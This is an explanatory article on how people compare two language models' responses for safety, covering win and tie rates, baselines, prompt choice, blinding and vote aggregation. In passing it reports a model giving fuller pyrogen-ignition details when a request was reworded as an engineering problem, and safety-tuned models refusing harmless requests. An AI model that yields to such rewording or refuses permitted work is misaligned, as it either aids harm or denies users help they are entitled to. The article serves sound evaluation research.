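# Human side-by-side evaluation of safety, appropriateness and usefulness in language-model responses

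## What is a side-by-side safety comparison?

In a side-by-side safety comparison, a person reads two responses to the same prompt, written by two versions of a language model, and says which is safer or that they tie. Researchers use it to find out whether an attempt to make a model less harmful has worked. They repeat the task over a set of prompts and publish a win rate, the percentage of prompts on which people judged the new version's response safer.

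A language model is a program that generates text by predicting which words are likely to come next. The prompt is what the user types, and the response is what the model writes back. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of human writing. Coyne (2026) explains in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that a model at this stage tends to reproduce the patterns in that writing, including harmful ones. Developers then correct this through safety tuning. The dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank alternative responses, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and developers adjust the language model until its responses score well with the second model. Other methods involve no further training. In *SEDATE*, Basu, Das and colleagues (2026) monitor the internal units of a model that respond to aggressive text and damp them while the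 model is writing.

Calling a model "safer" requires another model to compare it with, which researchers call the baseline. Ideally, the two models differ only in their safety tuning, so any difference in the votes is probably due to that tuning.

### One comparison from start to finish

Suppose a user asks how to reach a dead bulb above the stairs when their stepladder is too short. The baseline model suggests standing the stepladder on a solid kitchen table at the foot of the stairs. The safety-tuned model suggests borrowing a ladder with adjustable legs, switching off the light first and asking someone to hold the ladder. An annotator sees the prompt with the two responses below it, labelled A and B, but isn't shown which model wrote which. The annotator then judges which response is less likely to cause harm.

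Annotators can vote for A, B or a tie, though some studies do not allow ties. Nearly everyone would pick the adjustable ladder here, and the researchers would record a win for the safety-tuned model. A vote for the kitchen table would count as a loss. If both models had recommended the adjustable ladder in slightly different words, most annotators would probably call a tie.

Basu and colleagues asked their annotators almost exactly this question, with the two responses in random order, and then asked which response was clearer and easier to follow. Many researchers also ask about the usefulness of the same two responses, because a safe response can be useless. For example, a model that refused every question about ladders would do well on harm. Some researchers also ask about appropriateness, which is roughly whether the response suits the request and the person making it.

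### Safer and safe

If the baseline instead suggests putting a chair on the table and the safety-tuned model suggests putting the stepladder on the table, the safety-tuned model wins even though its advice still has the user standing on a stepladder on a table. If both models recommend the adjustable ladder and only one mentions the light switch, that model's response may well win too, although nobody would call the other response dangerous. The recorded vote is the same in both cases.

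To tell them apart, researchers need an absolute rating, in which the annotator judges one response on its own, either as safe or unsafe or on a scale. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) provides both kinds of judgement in a large public dataset. Each response has its own safety label, and each pair has a separate label for which response is more harmful.

A later check on that dataset shows that a response marked as the safer of two can still be unsafe. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, had an automated judge (a language model rating in place of a person) label each response in 43,452 of the dataset's pairs as safe or unsafe. The judge labelled 82.2% of the safer responses as unsafe and only 2.1% of the less safe ones as safe, so in at least four pairs out of five both responses were unsafe and the annotation had picked the less harmful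 one. The pattern was reversed in 49,388 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset that the AI company Anthropic released in 2022. There the judge labelled 87.2% of the "rejected" responses as safe and only 6.6% of the "chosen" ones as unsafe, so both were safe in at least four pairs out of five. Kumar and colleagues interpret "rejected" in that dataset as reflecting lower helpfulness. A different judge would draw the line between safe and unsafe elsewhere, but probably not far enough to close gaps this large.

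A tie does not show that either response is safe, since two bad responses can tie as easily as two good ones. *SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this limit in its own results. In its method, a model rewrites a sensitive prompt to bring out the legitimate need behind it, then answers that need. When seven models used the method without any training, an automated judge rated the new and old responses as tied on harmlessness for more than 90% of prompts for every model. Because ties could not establish absolute safety, the study also tested the models on 400 plainly harmful requests after training them on the rewritten answers. The best model complied with 0.25% of the requests and the worst with 38.8%.

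Comparison removes much of the effect of annotators' different standards. A strict annotator and a lenient one may disagree about whether the stepladder on the table is unsafe and still agree that it is worse than the adjustable ladder. But a comparison doesn't show how safe either response is, so some researchers rate safety separately. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), a study from OpenAI, reviewers voted on which of two responses was more helpful but rated the safety of each from 0 to 3. If the upper half of that scale counts as safe, 90% of responses from the model with the new safety training were safe, compared with 87% from its baseline. The two models were close, and about one response in ten was still unsafe, which a win rate would not have shown. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small study, four annotators scored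 responses to 30 prompts per model on separate scales for safety and helpfulness, and did not vote between responses.

*Command A* (2025), the technical report on a model from the company Cohere, distinguishes "absolute" safety, the rate of unsafe content in a model's responses, from "relative" safety, a comparison with another model's responses to the same prompts. The term "relative safety" can mislead, because when two responses are equally safe, the better-written one wins the comparison.

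### Why people judge, and why they judge so few prompts

A rule can detect slurs or the words "I can't help with that", but it is bad at detecting one dangerous step in a polite answer or a contemptuous tone in sound advice. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, expected human judgement to be most valuable in cases like these, where people's intuitions are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate".

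Language models now do much of this scoring, and do it far better than a list of rules, but human judgment remains the reference. Ji and colleagues call human evaluation the golden standard while conceding that it is hard to scale. At Cohere, three specialist annotators label each item in the set against which the company checks its automated evaluations. Basu and colleagues used human evaluators because automatic safety scores can reward evasive or degenerate text. A model that has been damped until it produces gibberish may score very well because its output is harmless.

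The obvious reason for small samples is cost, although a single comparison is inexpensive. In *CMD* (2023), a study of methods for making models less toxic, annotators spent about 30 seconds on each pair and earned $0.05. Longer responses take longer to read. If three people each spend five minutes on every pair and earn $12 an hour, the rate Manoranjan and colleagues paid, 50 prompts take 12.5 hours and cost $150, and 2,000 prompts take 500 hours and cost $6,000.

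The number of things to compare raises the cost most. Basu and colleagues tested their method on seven models in seven languages against three rival methods. Ten prompts for every combination would have meant 1,470 pairs. They showed people 70 pairs, all from one model and comparing their method with the best-scoring rival.

Researchers have a reason besides money to limit the number of prompts in a safety study, because each one gives annotators more potentially disturbing text to read. The material in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) can include hateful, discriminatory or otherwise disturbing text, and the annotators agreed to take part after learning how the researchers would use their labels. Bai and colleagues warned their workers about upsetting content and frequently invited them to switch to a different task.

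### From 2022 to the present

The present format comes largely from Bai and colleagues at Anthropic. Their crowdworkers, people hired online for short tasks, held conversations with a model and saw two possible responses at each turn. Workers on the helpfulness task chose the more helpful and honest response. Others tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. The researchers mostly let the workers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" "as they see fit", in the hope that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for the lack of a definition. The first batch contained 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmfulness, with no ties kept. The researchers used such votes to train models, and used similar votes to rank finished models against one another by win rate or by Elo score, the rating system used in chess. The main alternative at the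 time was absolute ratings, which Google had collected for its dialogue model LaMDA.

Later researchers still compared two responses but usually dropped the rating scale. *CMD* had nine annotators compare its method with earlier ones and reported the results as percentages of wins, losses and ties, now a familiar format. Researchers continued to collect more human votes as training data, and Ji and colleagues employed 28 full-time annotators for theirs. To evaluate a finished model, however, researchers now often use human votes only as a spot check. The study by Manoranjan and colleagues is typical. For each of 50 prompts, three crowdworkers compared a pair of responses and chose A, B or a tie. The results are in the appendix and are meant to confirm that the automated judge used for the main results can be trusted. Few papers attempt a study as large as OpenAI's, which used 2,000 prompts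 and three to five reviewers for each pair.

### What to ask of a reported win rate

A win rate means little unless the reader knows what the researchers compared the model with, which prompts they used, and who judged the responses.

Basu and colleagues found that their method was at least as safe as the baseline on 76% of prompts, counting both wins and ties. The baseline was the same model with an added instruction to answer responsibly. The figure might well be higher against the model with no protection at all, but the human study did not include that comparison. Yuan and colleagues used two kinds of baseline. One pair of models differed only in safety training. The other pair was two commercial products, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differed in design, training data and general ability. GPT-5 Thinking was safer, which matters to anyone choosing between the products, but safety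 training explains only part of the difference.

The choice of prompts matters as much. Yuan and colleagues used only prompts about illicit behaviour, drawn from real ChatGPT use, and included innocent, ambiguous and malicious requests. Manoranjan and colleagues sampled from a safety benchmark in which about four-fifths of the English prompts are labelled moderately or highly harmful. A model could do well on one set and badly on the other. A win rate is also an average over all the prompts in a set. Bai and colleagues list as a limitation that they studied their models' average behaviour and had not addressed the worst case.

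Manoranjan and colleagues hired crowdworkers from four English-speaking countries as judges, while Cohere used in-house specialists. OpenAI picked reviewers with a good record on knowledge work and did not show them its safety policy, so that their ratings would reflect how the general public perceives safety. These choices can change the result. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's own researchers agreed with crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, where chance agreement would be 50%.

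Coyne argues that researchers seldom make clear what role annotators' judgements are meant to play. Annotators may be applying the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge, in which case the designers can overrule them. They may be providing evidence about the facts or about what a community finds acceptable. Or they may be speaking for the public with some authority of their own, which Coyne says requires a random or representative sample. The crowdworkers of 2022 would not have met that condition, because roughly twenty of them produced about 80% of the data when the researchers first checked.

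## How is a study set up so that the votes reflect the responses?

An annotator's vote can depend on things other than the two responses, such as which one is on the left or a guess about which model wrote it. The result also depends on choices researchers make before anyone votes, above all which prompts to use. Much of the design work goes into removing these influences, or at least keeping them from favouring either model.

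*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) includes a small side-by-side study. The researchers trained LLaMA, a language model from Meta, on 20,000 general examples of following instructions. They trained other versions on the same examples plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples, which showed the model how to respond to harmful instructions. Most of their testing was automatic, but two of the authors also compared responses by hand. They compared the version without safety examples to the versions with 500 and 2,000, using 50 instructions from each of three datasets: ordinary requests, malicious requests, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. For each pair, they recorded whether the first response was better, the second was better, both were good, or both were poor.

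### Choosing the prompts

Yuan and colleagues sort prompts into three kinds by their text alone. A malicious prompt states or strongly implies a harmful purpose. A benign prompt is clearly harmless. A dual-use prompt looks legitimate but could lead to harm if the answer is detailed enough. In their example of dual use, a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display might be preparing for the Fourth of July or building explosives. To study over-refusal, in which a model declines a request it could have answered safely, researchers add benign prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill weeds.

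Openly malicious prompts may not separate two models that have both had safety training, because both will often refuse, leaving annotators little to choose between. Yuan and colleagues compared their new safety training with the older kind and had another model grade the responses. The new training made responses safer on dual-use prompts, but safety on malicious and benign prompts stayed about the same, so a study that used only malicious prompts would have missed the improvement.

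Small changes in phrasing can matter as much. Yuan and colleagues asked o3, which had the older training, for the electrical details of igniting a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks. It answered in full when they phrased the request like an engineering problem, but refused the same information when they began with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance". GPT-5, which had the new training, withheld the details even when they used the engineering phrasing, and suggested safer sources of help. Annotators comparing the two models would probably vote for GPT-5 on the engineering phrasing and might well call the other a tie.

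In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, the result depended on the dataset. The two authors found the safety-tuned versions safer on malicious requests, where the version without safety examples had given unsafe responses to 44 of the first 50. They saw no big drop in quality on ordinary requests. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, they often preferred the version without safety examples because the safety-tuned versions tended to refuse. The version with 2,000 safety examples was needlessly cautious on more than half of these requests.

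A single figure for all three datasets would have depended on how many prompts came from each. Suppose a safety-tuned model gets the "better" vote on 80% of malicious prompts and loses on 10%, but wins on 20% of the harmless lookalikes and loses on 60%. With 80 malicious prompts and 20 lookalikes, it wins 68 comparisons and loses 20. With 20 malicious prompts and 80 lookalikes, it wins 32 and loses 50. Either mix is acceptable, but researchers should choose one before they see the responses and report each kind of prompt separately, as the LLaMA researchers did.

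The labels are approximate too. Yuan and colleagues warn that their automatic classifier tended to label arguably dual-use prompts as malicious. Prompt sets also go out of date. The lookalikes in the LLaMA study came from XSTest, which mixes harmless prompts that sound dangerous with unsafe ones. AIMS's *XSTest* page, part of a Stanford catalogue of AI tests, now marks the set as saturated, which generally means that the best models score too well to be told apart by their scores, so two current models would probably tie on most of its prompts.

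Researchers can also let the annotators write the prompts. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI recruited 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and security and asked them to try to plan violent attacks with its help. Each message went to both GPT-5 Thinking and o3, and the experts rated which response was safer. They chose GPT-5 Thinking 65.1% of the time. Experts can find weaknesses that a fixed list of prompts would miss. But they adapt each message to the responses they have read, so a later model will get different prompts and its win rate will not be directly comparable.

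### Choosing the baseline

The LLaMA researchers compared versions of the same original model that were trained on the same 20,000 general examples and differed only in their safety examples.

The choice among reasonable baselines can still decide the result. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) developed a way to train a model to be less harmful without human votes, then had people compare the new model with three baselines. An average score of 4.5 means that neither model was ahead, and higher scores favour the new model. In one set of comparisons, it scored 5.44 for harmlessness against the original LLaMA, which had no such training, and 5.62 against a model trained on another model's judgements. Against a model trained to imitate responses written under instructions to be harmless, it scored 4.51, which is almost exactly even.

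Yang and colleagues had to rebuild the second of those baselines, since the original code and models were not public. A rebuilt baseline may be weaker than the original, because researchers usually have more reason to perfect their own method than another team's.

A less safe baseline also leaves more room for improvement. The LLaMA researchers counted 44 unsafe responses out of 50 from their own version without safety examples and 24 from Guanaco, a model that other people had trained on a different public dataset. A perfectly safe model could therefore replace 20 more unsafe responses in a comparison with the first than with the second. The controlled baseline in Yuan and colleagues' study had already had full refusal training, so their result compares one kind of safety training with another.

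### Generating the responses

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and developers control this variation mainly through a setting called temperature. At a low temperature the model nearly always picks the likeliest next word, and at a higher one it picks less likely words more often. The LLaMA researchers used a temperature of 0.1, which gives something close to each model's most typical answer. Low temperatures make a study easier to repeat, but they can hide dangerous answers that a model gives only occasionally. If people will use the model at a higher temperature, the study should probably use that one. Both models should have the same settings and length limit, or annotators may mark down a response because it stops mid-sentence.

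One response per prompt can miss a rare failure, even at the right temperature. If a model gives a dangerous answer one time in ten, a single response will miss it 90% of the time, and four responses will miss it 66% of the time. Yuan and colleagues generated four responses per prompt from each model and had another model grade each one separately. Human annotators would have to read four times as much, so most researchers are better off showing one response from each model and spending the money on more prompts. They should show the first response generated or one chosen at random, because regenerating a response that looks odd lets the researcher influence which model wins.

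### Hiding the model and the order

Annotators who know which model is supposed to be safer may give it the benefit of the doubt, so researchers hide the models' names. In the LLaMA study, two authors compared the responses with the names hidden, but they could probably still tell which model had written many of them. The answers in the safety examples came from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model whose refusals contained phrases like "as an AI language model", and a model trained on those answers tends to pick up the same phrases. The researchers also counted refusals by looking for responses that began with "No" or "I am sorry", and anyone who knew the training data would have had a good idea which model had written such a response.

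Annotators can also recognise a model by the length of its responses. When Yang and colleagues asked what Thomas Edison invented, the original LLaMA answered "An alkaline battery" and one rival model answered "The light bulb", while their own model wrote more than a hundred words. In the fireworks example, o3 refused in one sentence, while GPT-5 explained its refusal and offered two lists of suggestions. An annotator who had seen ten such pairs could probably tell which model wrote which response in the next ten. The problem is worse in long conversations like those in OpenAI's expert study, because someone who recognises a model from its first reply may recognise it in every later reply.

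Researchers can't remove every clue to which model wrote a response, because the way a model refuses is part of what the annotators are judging. OpenAI attributes the experts' preference for GPT-5 Thinking partly to how much detail the responses gave. Less detail in an attack plan is safer, even if it also makes the model easier to recognise. Researchers can remove incidental differences such as headings and bold type, and can give each annotator only a few pairs so that nobody has time to learn the models' styles. They can also ask annotators at the end to guess which responses came from the safety-tuned model. If the guesses are right much more than half the time, the blinding failed, although the votes may still have been fair.

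Randomising the order of the responses keeps their position from systematically favouring one model. Some people favour whatever they read first, and a bored annotator may click on the left every time. Suppose ten votes out of 100 are careless clicks on the left. If the safety-tuned model's response is always on the left, that model gets all ten votes. If the order is random, each model gets about five, so the careless votes add noise without favouring either model. Yang and colleagues and the LLaMA researchers both randomised the order.

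In a small study, random placement can still put one model on the left too often. With 50 prompts, it is safer to put each model on the left exactly 25 times, in random order. When several people judge the same pair, about half should see it with the positions swapped. Researchers should also record the positions so they can check whether responses on the left won more often.

### Wording the question

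"Which response is better?" and "Which response is safer?" can have opposite answers. If someone asks how to kill the weeds in their garden, a refusal is safe but useless. In the LLaMA study, the researchers themselves judged which response was better, so their votes against the safety-tuned versions on such requests are evidence of over-refusal and should not be counted as safety losses.

The researchers took "better" votes for the safety-tuned versions on malicious requests as evidence that those versions were safer. This is usually reasonable, because the better response to a request for burglary instructions is nearly always the one that doesn't give them. But when both models refused, voters may have just preferred the more polite response, and when both complied, the better written one. The votes alone don't show how often this happened.

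Yang and colleagues asked about harmlessness and helpfulness separately. On the same prompts, their model scored 5.62 for harmlessness and 4.64 for helpfulness against the rival they had rebuilt. If they had asked only which response was better, they would have got one score, between those two or perhaps outside that range, depending on what each annotator cared about.

Even when a question asks only about harm, its wording can change the answer. Yang and colleagues reprint instructions that Anthropic wrote for a language model choosing the less harmful of two responses. One version asks only which response is less harmful. Another adds a warning against responses that are "too preachy". A third asks for the response that is also more "age-appropriate" and "family-friendly". A safe but sanctimonious lecture could win under the first version and lose under the second, while a frank answer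 to an adult's question about contraception might do well under the first and badly under the third. Readers of a win rate should therefore look for the exact question, and researchers should print it.

Definitions can also be too strict. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) retell the story of researchers who sorted television programmes by how violent they were. Following the researchers' strict rules, annotators agreed very well, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Kraus and Kroll recommend clear task instructions but advise researchers to rely on people's ordinary understanding of ideas that are hard to define. In a safety study, it probably makes sense to tell annotators whose safety counts and whether to assume that the user will act on the response, but a ten-page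 definition of harm is likely to hurt more than it helps.

### Offering ties, forcing a choice or using a scale

The LLaMA researchers replaced the usual tie option with "both poor" and "both good", which separates pairs of bad responses from pairs of good ones. But two equally mediocre responses fit neither option, and a vote of "better" doesn't show whether the preferred response was good.

If researchers force a choice, annotators who see no difference have to guess. Suppose that on 100 prompts the safety-tuned model is really safer on 30, less safe on 10, and level with the baseline on 60. If annotators can call a tie, the model wins 30% and loses 10%. If they can't, it also wins about half of the 60, so it wins about 60% and loses about 40%. The gap is 20 points either way, but "safer on 60% of prompts" sounds more impressive than "safer on 30%". Forcing a choice does stop annotators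 from calling a tie whenever a pair is hard to judge, and it makes most sense when researchers expect clear differences.

Yang and colleagues had people compare 200 examples for each pair of models, on a scale from 1 (the first response was much better) to 8 (the second was much better). The scale had no midpoint, so annotators had to favor one response, even if only slightly. The researchers then converted each answer into a score for each response, with higher scores being better. If an annotator answered 3, for example, the first response got 6 and the second got 3.

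Unlike a simple vote, a scale can distinguish a response that tells someone to stand a stepladder on a table from one that forgets to mention the light switch. But an average score doesn't show how often each model won. The average of 5.44 against the original LLaMA could have come from a mixture of 5s and 6s, which would mean the new model won every comparison, or from 8s on 36% of prompts and 4s, which are narrow losses, on the other 64%. The true pattern was probably somewhere between these extremes. Researchers who use a scale should publish how many votes fell at each point so that readers can work out the win rate.

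Other studies avoid the effect of left-right placement by having annotators rate responses one at a time. In *Negating Negatives* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2024), two annotators rated single responses for harmlessness and helpfulness without knowing which model had written them. Three models each answered 200 prompts, giving 600 responses to read. Comparing every pair of models would have meant 600 pairs, or twice as much reading. With single ratings, a response may still look better right after a terrible one, and differences between annotators' standards matter more than in side-by-side comparisons.

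### Choosing and training the annotators

Researchers are convenient annotators for their own study because they understand the task, cost nothing extra and are unlikely to click at random. But they also know what they hope to find. In the LLaMA study, the two authors voted against their own safety-tuned versions on many of the harmless requests. These votes don't establish that they were impartial, because the result also supported their argument that too much safety training makes models refuse harmless requests.

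The direction of their findings is still probably right. Two automated measures also found less harm from the safety-tuned versions, and the untuned model gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious requests, so it would not be hard to improve on. The size of the difference is less certain, because an author's hopes are most likely to affect the vote when the responses are close. Even two people from outside the project would have been a better choice to judge those cases.

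Outside annotators need some preparation. Kraus and Kroll recommend practice rounds, short sessions to limit fatigue, and a pilot study to check that people understand the task. In their own study, they asked 86 people who resembled their product's intended users whether questions called for an answer based on opinions or values. Each person saw an example and a practice question, then answered only ten real questions. The researchers also included a control question to test understanding and attention, and removed the answers of the six people who failed it. In a safety study, the control could be a pair in which one response recommends standing on a table stacked on another table.

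Who should judge the responses depends on the prompts. Almost anyone can judge advice about ladders, but most people can't tell whether a plan for an attack would work, which is presumably why OpenAI recruited security experts. Annotators' backgrounds also affect what they regard as harmful, so some disagreement will remain however well the researchers train them.

### Deciding how many people judge each prompt

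With one annotator per prompt, one mistake or unusual opinion decides the result. With two, as in the LLaMA study, a disagreement leaves no majority. Three can settle a choice between two responses, but if they can also call a tie, or have four possible answers as in that study, they can all give different answers. Researchers therefore need a rule for split votes however many annotators they use.

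Kraus and Kroll collected about 16 answers to each of their 50 questions and averaged them. When they used only some of the 800 answers, larger subsets gave patterns closer to the full result. Collecting many answers per question is therefore useful when researchers want to know how opinion is divided. For a win rate, it is usually better to spend money on more prompts once each pair has three or so annotators, because extra votes make the verdict on a prompt more reliable but don't make a set of 50 prompts more representative.

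### Fixing the analysis in advance

Kraus and Kroll advise researchers to think through their statistical tests before building the final task, because the tests depend on the form of the answers. Ratings from 1 to 8 need different tests from choices between two responses, and researchers who find this out after collecting the answers may not be able to use them properly.

A written plan also makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis after seeing the votes. Researchers can choose whether to count a tie as half a win or leave it out, whether to drop annotators for being careless, and which group of prompts to put in the abstract. The LLaMA study had three datasets and two safety-tuned versions, which made six comparisons. If there were no real differences and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 26%, assuming the comparisons were independent.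 The researchers reported results from all three datasets, including the one where their safety-tuned versions did badly, but readers would not have known if they had left that one out.

The study plan should name the main question and the main comparison, and set rules for ties, split votes and excluded annotators. Researchers can preregister the plan by posting a dated public copy before collecting votes for the main study. They can run a pilot first and change any wording that people misunderstand. But they should leave the pilot votes out of the final count, because seeing those votes may have influenced their choice of new wording.

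## How do votes become safety win and loss rates?

Suppose annotators have compared a safety-tuned model with its baseline on 100 prompts, and the researchers have one verdict for each prompt. The safety-tuned model's response was safer on 30 prompts and less safe on 12, and the other 58 were ties. The researchers divide each count by the number of prompts:

- Safety win rate = wins ÷ prompts = 30 ÷ 100 = 30%
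- Safety loss rate = losses ÷ prompts = 12 ÷ 100 = 12%
- Net safety difference = win rate − loss rate = 18 percentage points

The tie rate is whatever remains, here 58%. Whether a lead of 30 to 12 could be luck is a separate question.

Papers define "win rate" in at least four ways, which give results from 30% to 88% for these 100 prompts.

### Four summaries of the same votes

In the table, W, T and L are the numbers of wins, ties and losses, and N is the number of prompts. The last column gives the result for two equally safe models that also tied on 58 prompts and won 21 each.

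| Summary | Formula | 30 wins, 58 ties, 12 losses | 21 wins, 58 ties, 21 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins over all prompts | W ÷ N | 30% | 21% |
| Ties dropped | W ÷ (W + L) | 71% | 50% |
| Ties count half | (W + ½T) ÷ N | 59% | 50% |
| At least as safe | (W + T) ÷ N | 88% | 79% |

*AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026), a study of models that imitate judges' questions in court, reports the share of all comparisons that a model wins as its "strict win rate". A tie lowers this figure as much as a loss does, so a model that wins on 30% of prompts may have lost on 12% of them or on 70%.

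*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) excludes ties from its win rates. Annotators compared a model's ordinary advice with advice from a system that checks and rewrites its own output, and chose the one that better matched a list of values. One version of the system won 72.4% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The researchers tested each version on 60 scenarios, so this could mean 42 wins, 16 losses and 2 ties, or 21 wins, 8 losses and 31 ties. The first is more likely because they told annotators to use ties sparingly.

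Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ActReview*, counted each tie as half a win when people compared AI-written feedback on research papers. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026), which presents a method for making models safer, uses the same formula for an automated judge's verdicts on the general quality of answers. Under this rule, 50% always means that neither model is ahead. Doubling the score and subtracting 100 gives the win rate minus the loss rate, so 59% becomes 18 points. But in 100 comparisons, a score of 59% could come from 59 wins and 41 losses or from 18 wins, 82 ties and no losses, a difference that would matter to anyone deciding whether to release the model.

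Basu and colleagues reported how often their method was at least as safe as the baseline. In the example, this rate is 88%, so the safety-tuned model lost on 12% of prompts. The baseline was at least as safe as the safety-tuned model on 70% of prompts. Two equally safe models with the same share of ties would each score 79%, so 88% is only 9 points above what an equally safe model would score.

A reader who knows the tie rate can convert any of these figures into the others. The 30% win rate equals the ties-dropped figure times the share of prompts that were not ties (71.4% × 42%), the half-tie figure minus half the tie rate (59 − 29), or the at-least-as-safe figure minus the full tie rate (88 − 58). Converting the win rate into the other figures requires either the tie rate or the loss rate.

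Dropping ties also makes a lead look bigger. In the example, the gap between the models grows from 18 points to 43. The effect is smaller when ties are rare. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analyses human preference data in which the typical pair of models tied in 11.4% of comparisons. Closely matched pairs tied in 21.1%, so dropping ties exaggerates the lead most for those pairs. Safety comparisons can produce far more ties than that, especially when both models refuse.

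The simplest solution is to publish the win, tie and loss rates, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) does. An automated judge rated the paper's model more harmless than a rival on 46 of 100 prompts, less harmless on 29 and tied on 25. Counting each tie as half a win gives 58.5%, almost the same as in the 30/58/12 example, although the paper's model lost more than twice as often as the model in that example.

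### Separating wins from ties in the SEDATE study

The human study of SEDATE, the damping method that Basu and colleagues published in October 2026, shows how much a missing tie rate can matter. Annotators compared SEDATE with the instruction-only baseline on 10 prompts in each of seven languages: English, Spanish, French, Italian, German, Chinese and Japanese. They judged safety and coherence separately and could call a tie on either.

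SEDATE was at least as safe on 53 of the 70 prompts (76%) and less safe on 17. It was at least as coherent on 46 (66%) and less coherent on 24. The published table combines wins and ties in one column, so the net safety difference could be anywhere from 24 percentage points against SEDATE, if all 53 were ties, to 51 points in its favour, if all were wins. SEDATE had more wins than losses on safety only if at least 18 of the 53 were wins.

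Basu and colleagues also had an automated judge compare the two methods on about 7,000 prompts for each of seven models, and for this comparison they did publish wins and ties separately. The table shows the results for three of the models as percentages. Llama-base is the model from the human study.

| Model | Wins | Ties | Losses | Wins plus ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-base | 68.7% | 13.4% | 17.9% | 82.1% |
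| Mistral-base | 81.1% | 9.3% | 9.6% | 90.4% |
| Aya-instruct | 40.7% | 50.7% | 8.6% | 91.4% |

If people called ties in the same proportion as the judge did for Llama-base, the 53 prompts would split into about 44 wins and 9 ties. The true number of wins was probably lower. The judge was told to choose the more relevant, coherent and concise answer when two were equally safe, so it had less reason to call a tie than people who were asked only about harm. It was also told which answer came from SEDATE. Still, SEDATE probably won more often than it lost, because 44 is far above 18.

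The combined figure is a poor way to compare results, as the other two models show. SEDATE's wins plus ties were slightly higher on Aya-instruct than on Mistral-base, but it won only half as often. Aya-instruct already refused many of the harmful requests, so SEDATE had less to improve.

Basu and colleagues conclude from the human study that the gain in safety did not reduce coherence. Their figures don't establish this, because the 24 losses on coherence could outnumber the wins among the other 46 prompts, some of which may be ties. In Italian, SEDATE was less coherent than the baseline on 6 of 10 prompts and less safe on only 1, so at least 5 of its responses were less coherent without being less safe. SEDATE was at least as safe on 9 of the 10 Italian prompts and 5 of the 10 Chinese ones, but these single-language results are rough because one prompt changes the rate by 10 percentage points.

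### What the rates hide about absolute safety

Suppose annotators also label every response as safe or unsafe. The safety-tuned model gives safe responses to 92 of 100 prompts, and the baseline to 80. If a win means that only the safety-tuned model's response was safe, and a loss means that only the baseline's was, how many wins and losses are there?

The answer depends on whether the two models fail on the same prompts. Let *x* be the number of prompts on which both responses are unsafe. The totals then fix every other cell:

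| | Baseline safe | Baseline unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety-tuned model safe** | 72 + *x* (tie) | 20 − *x* (win) | 92 |
| **Safety-tuned model unsafe** | 8 − *x* (loss) | *x* (tie) | 8 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The safety-tuned model has 8 unsafe responses, so *x* can be anything from 0 to 8. If the baseline also failed on all 8 of those prompts, there are 12 wins and no losses, a win rate of 100% with ties excluded. If the baseline was safe on all 8, there are 20 wins and 8 losses, and the win rate is 71%.

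The net difference is 12 points in both cases, because subtracting losses from wins cancels *x*. But with 12 wins and no losses, the safety tuning fixed 12 unsafe responses and introduced no new ones, whereas with 20 wins and 8 losses, it fixed 20 and introduced 8, which might have something in common that the developer could correct. Separate safety scores of 92% and 80% can't distinguish these cases, so researchers have to keep the labels for each prompt together.

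Win and loss rates are even less informative about how often a model's responses are safe. In the result with 12 wins, no losses and 88 ties, the safety-tuned model was safe on all 100 prompts if both responses were safe in every tie, but on only 12 if both were unsafe in every tie.

Real votes are an even looser guide to how many safe responses each model gave, because annotators also choose between two safe responses or two unsafe ones. In the 30/58/12 example, all 42 wins and losses could be choices of this kind. The two models would then have given the same number of safe responses, despite the net difference of 18 points.

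Some studies collect part of the missing information. *CoArena* (2026), which ranks AI agents that operate computers, lets people mark both results as unacceptable. It records this as a separate label but counts it as a tie when calculating the ratings, so the ratings don't distinguish it from other ties. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* has a similar option and reports a "bad rate" for each model beside its win rates. A safety study could do the same with almost no extra effort.

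### Combining several annotators' votes

The examples so far have had one verdict per prompt, but most studies collect several votes per prompt and have to combine them. Suppose three annotators compare two answers about the dead bulb above the stairs. One votes for the safety-tuned model because its answer mentions switching off the light. Another votes for the baseline because its answer is short enough that someone might follow it. The third votes for a tie.

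Under majority voting, a verdict needs more than half the votes, so this prompt has no result. Researchers can record it as a tie, as *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) does when five annotators split two, two and one. They can also leave it out, as Manoranjan and colleagues did when they checked their automated judge against the human majority. Leaving prompts out reduces the denominator of the win rate, so researchers should report how many they dropped.

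With averaging, each of the three votes counts as a third of a verdict. The ladder prompt adds a third of a win, a third of a tie and a third of a loss, so the net difference does not change.

Adjudication means another person decides. In *Swiss4Arg* (2026), twelve annotators labelled the parts of written arguments. Majority voting settled most labels, and a designated adjudicator decided the remaining 107 ties using the annotation guidelines. For the ladder prompt, an adjudicator would choose a win, a loss or a tie. This always produces an answer, but it is one person's opinion, so the adjudicator needs the same blinding as the annotators.

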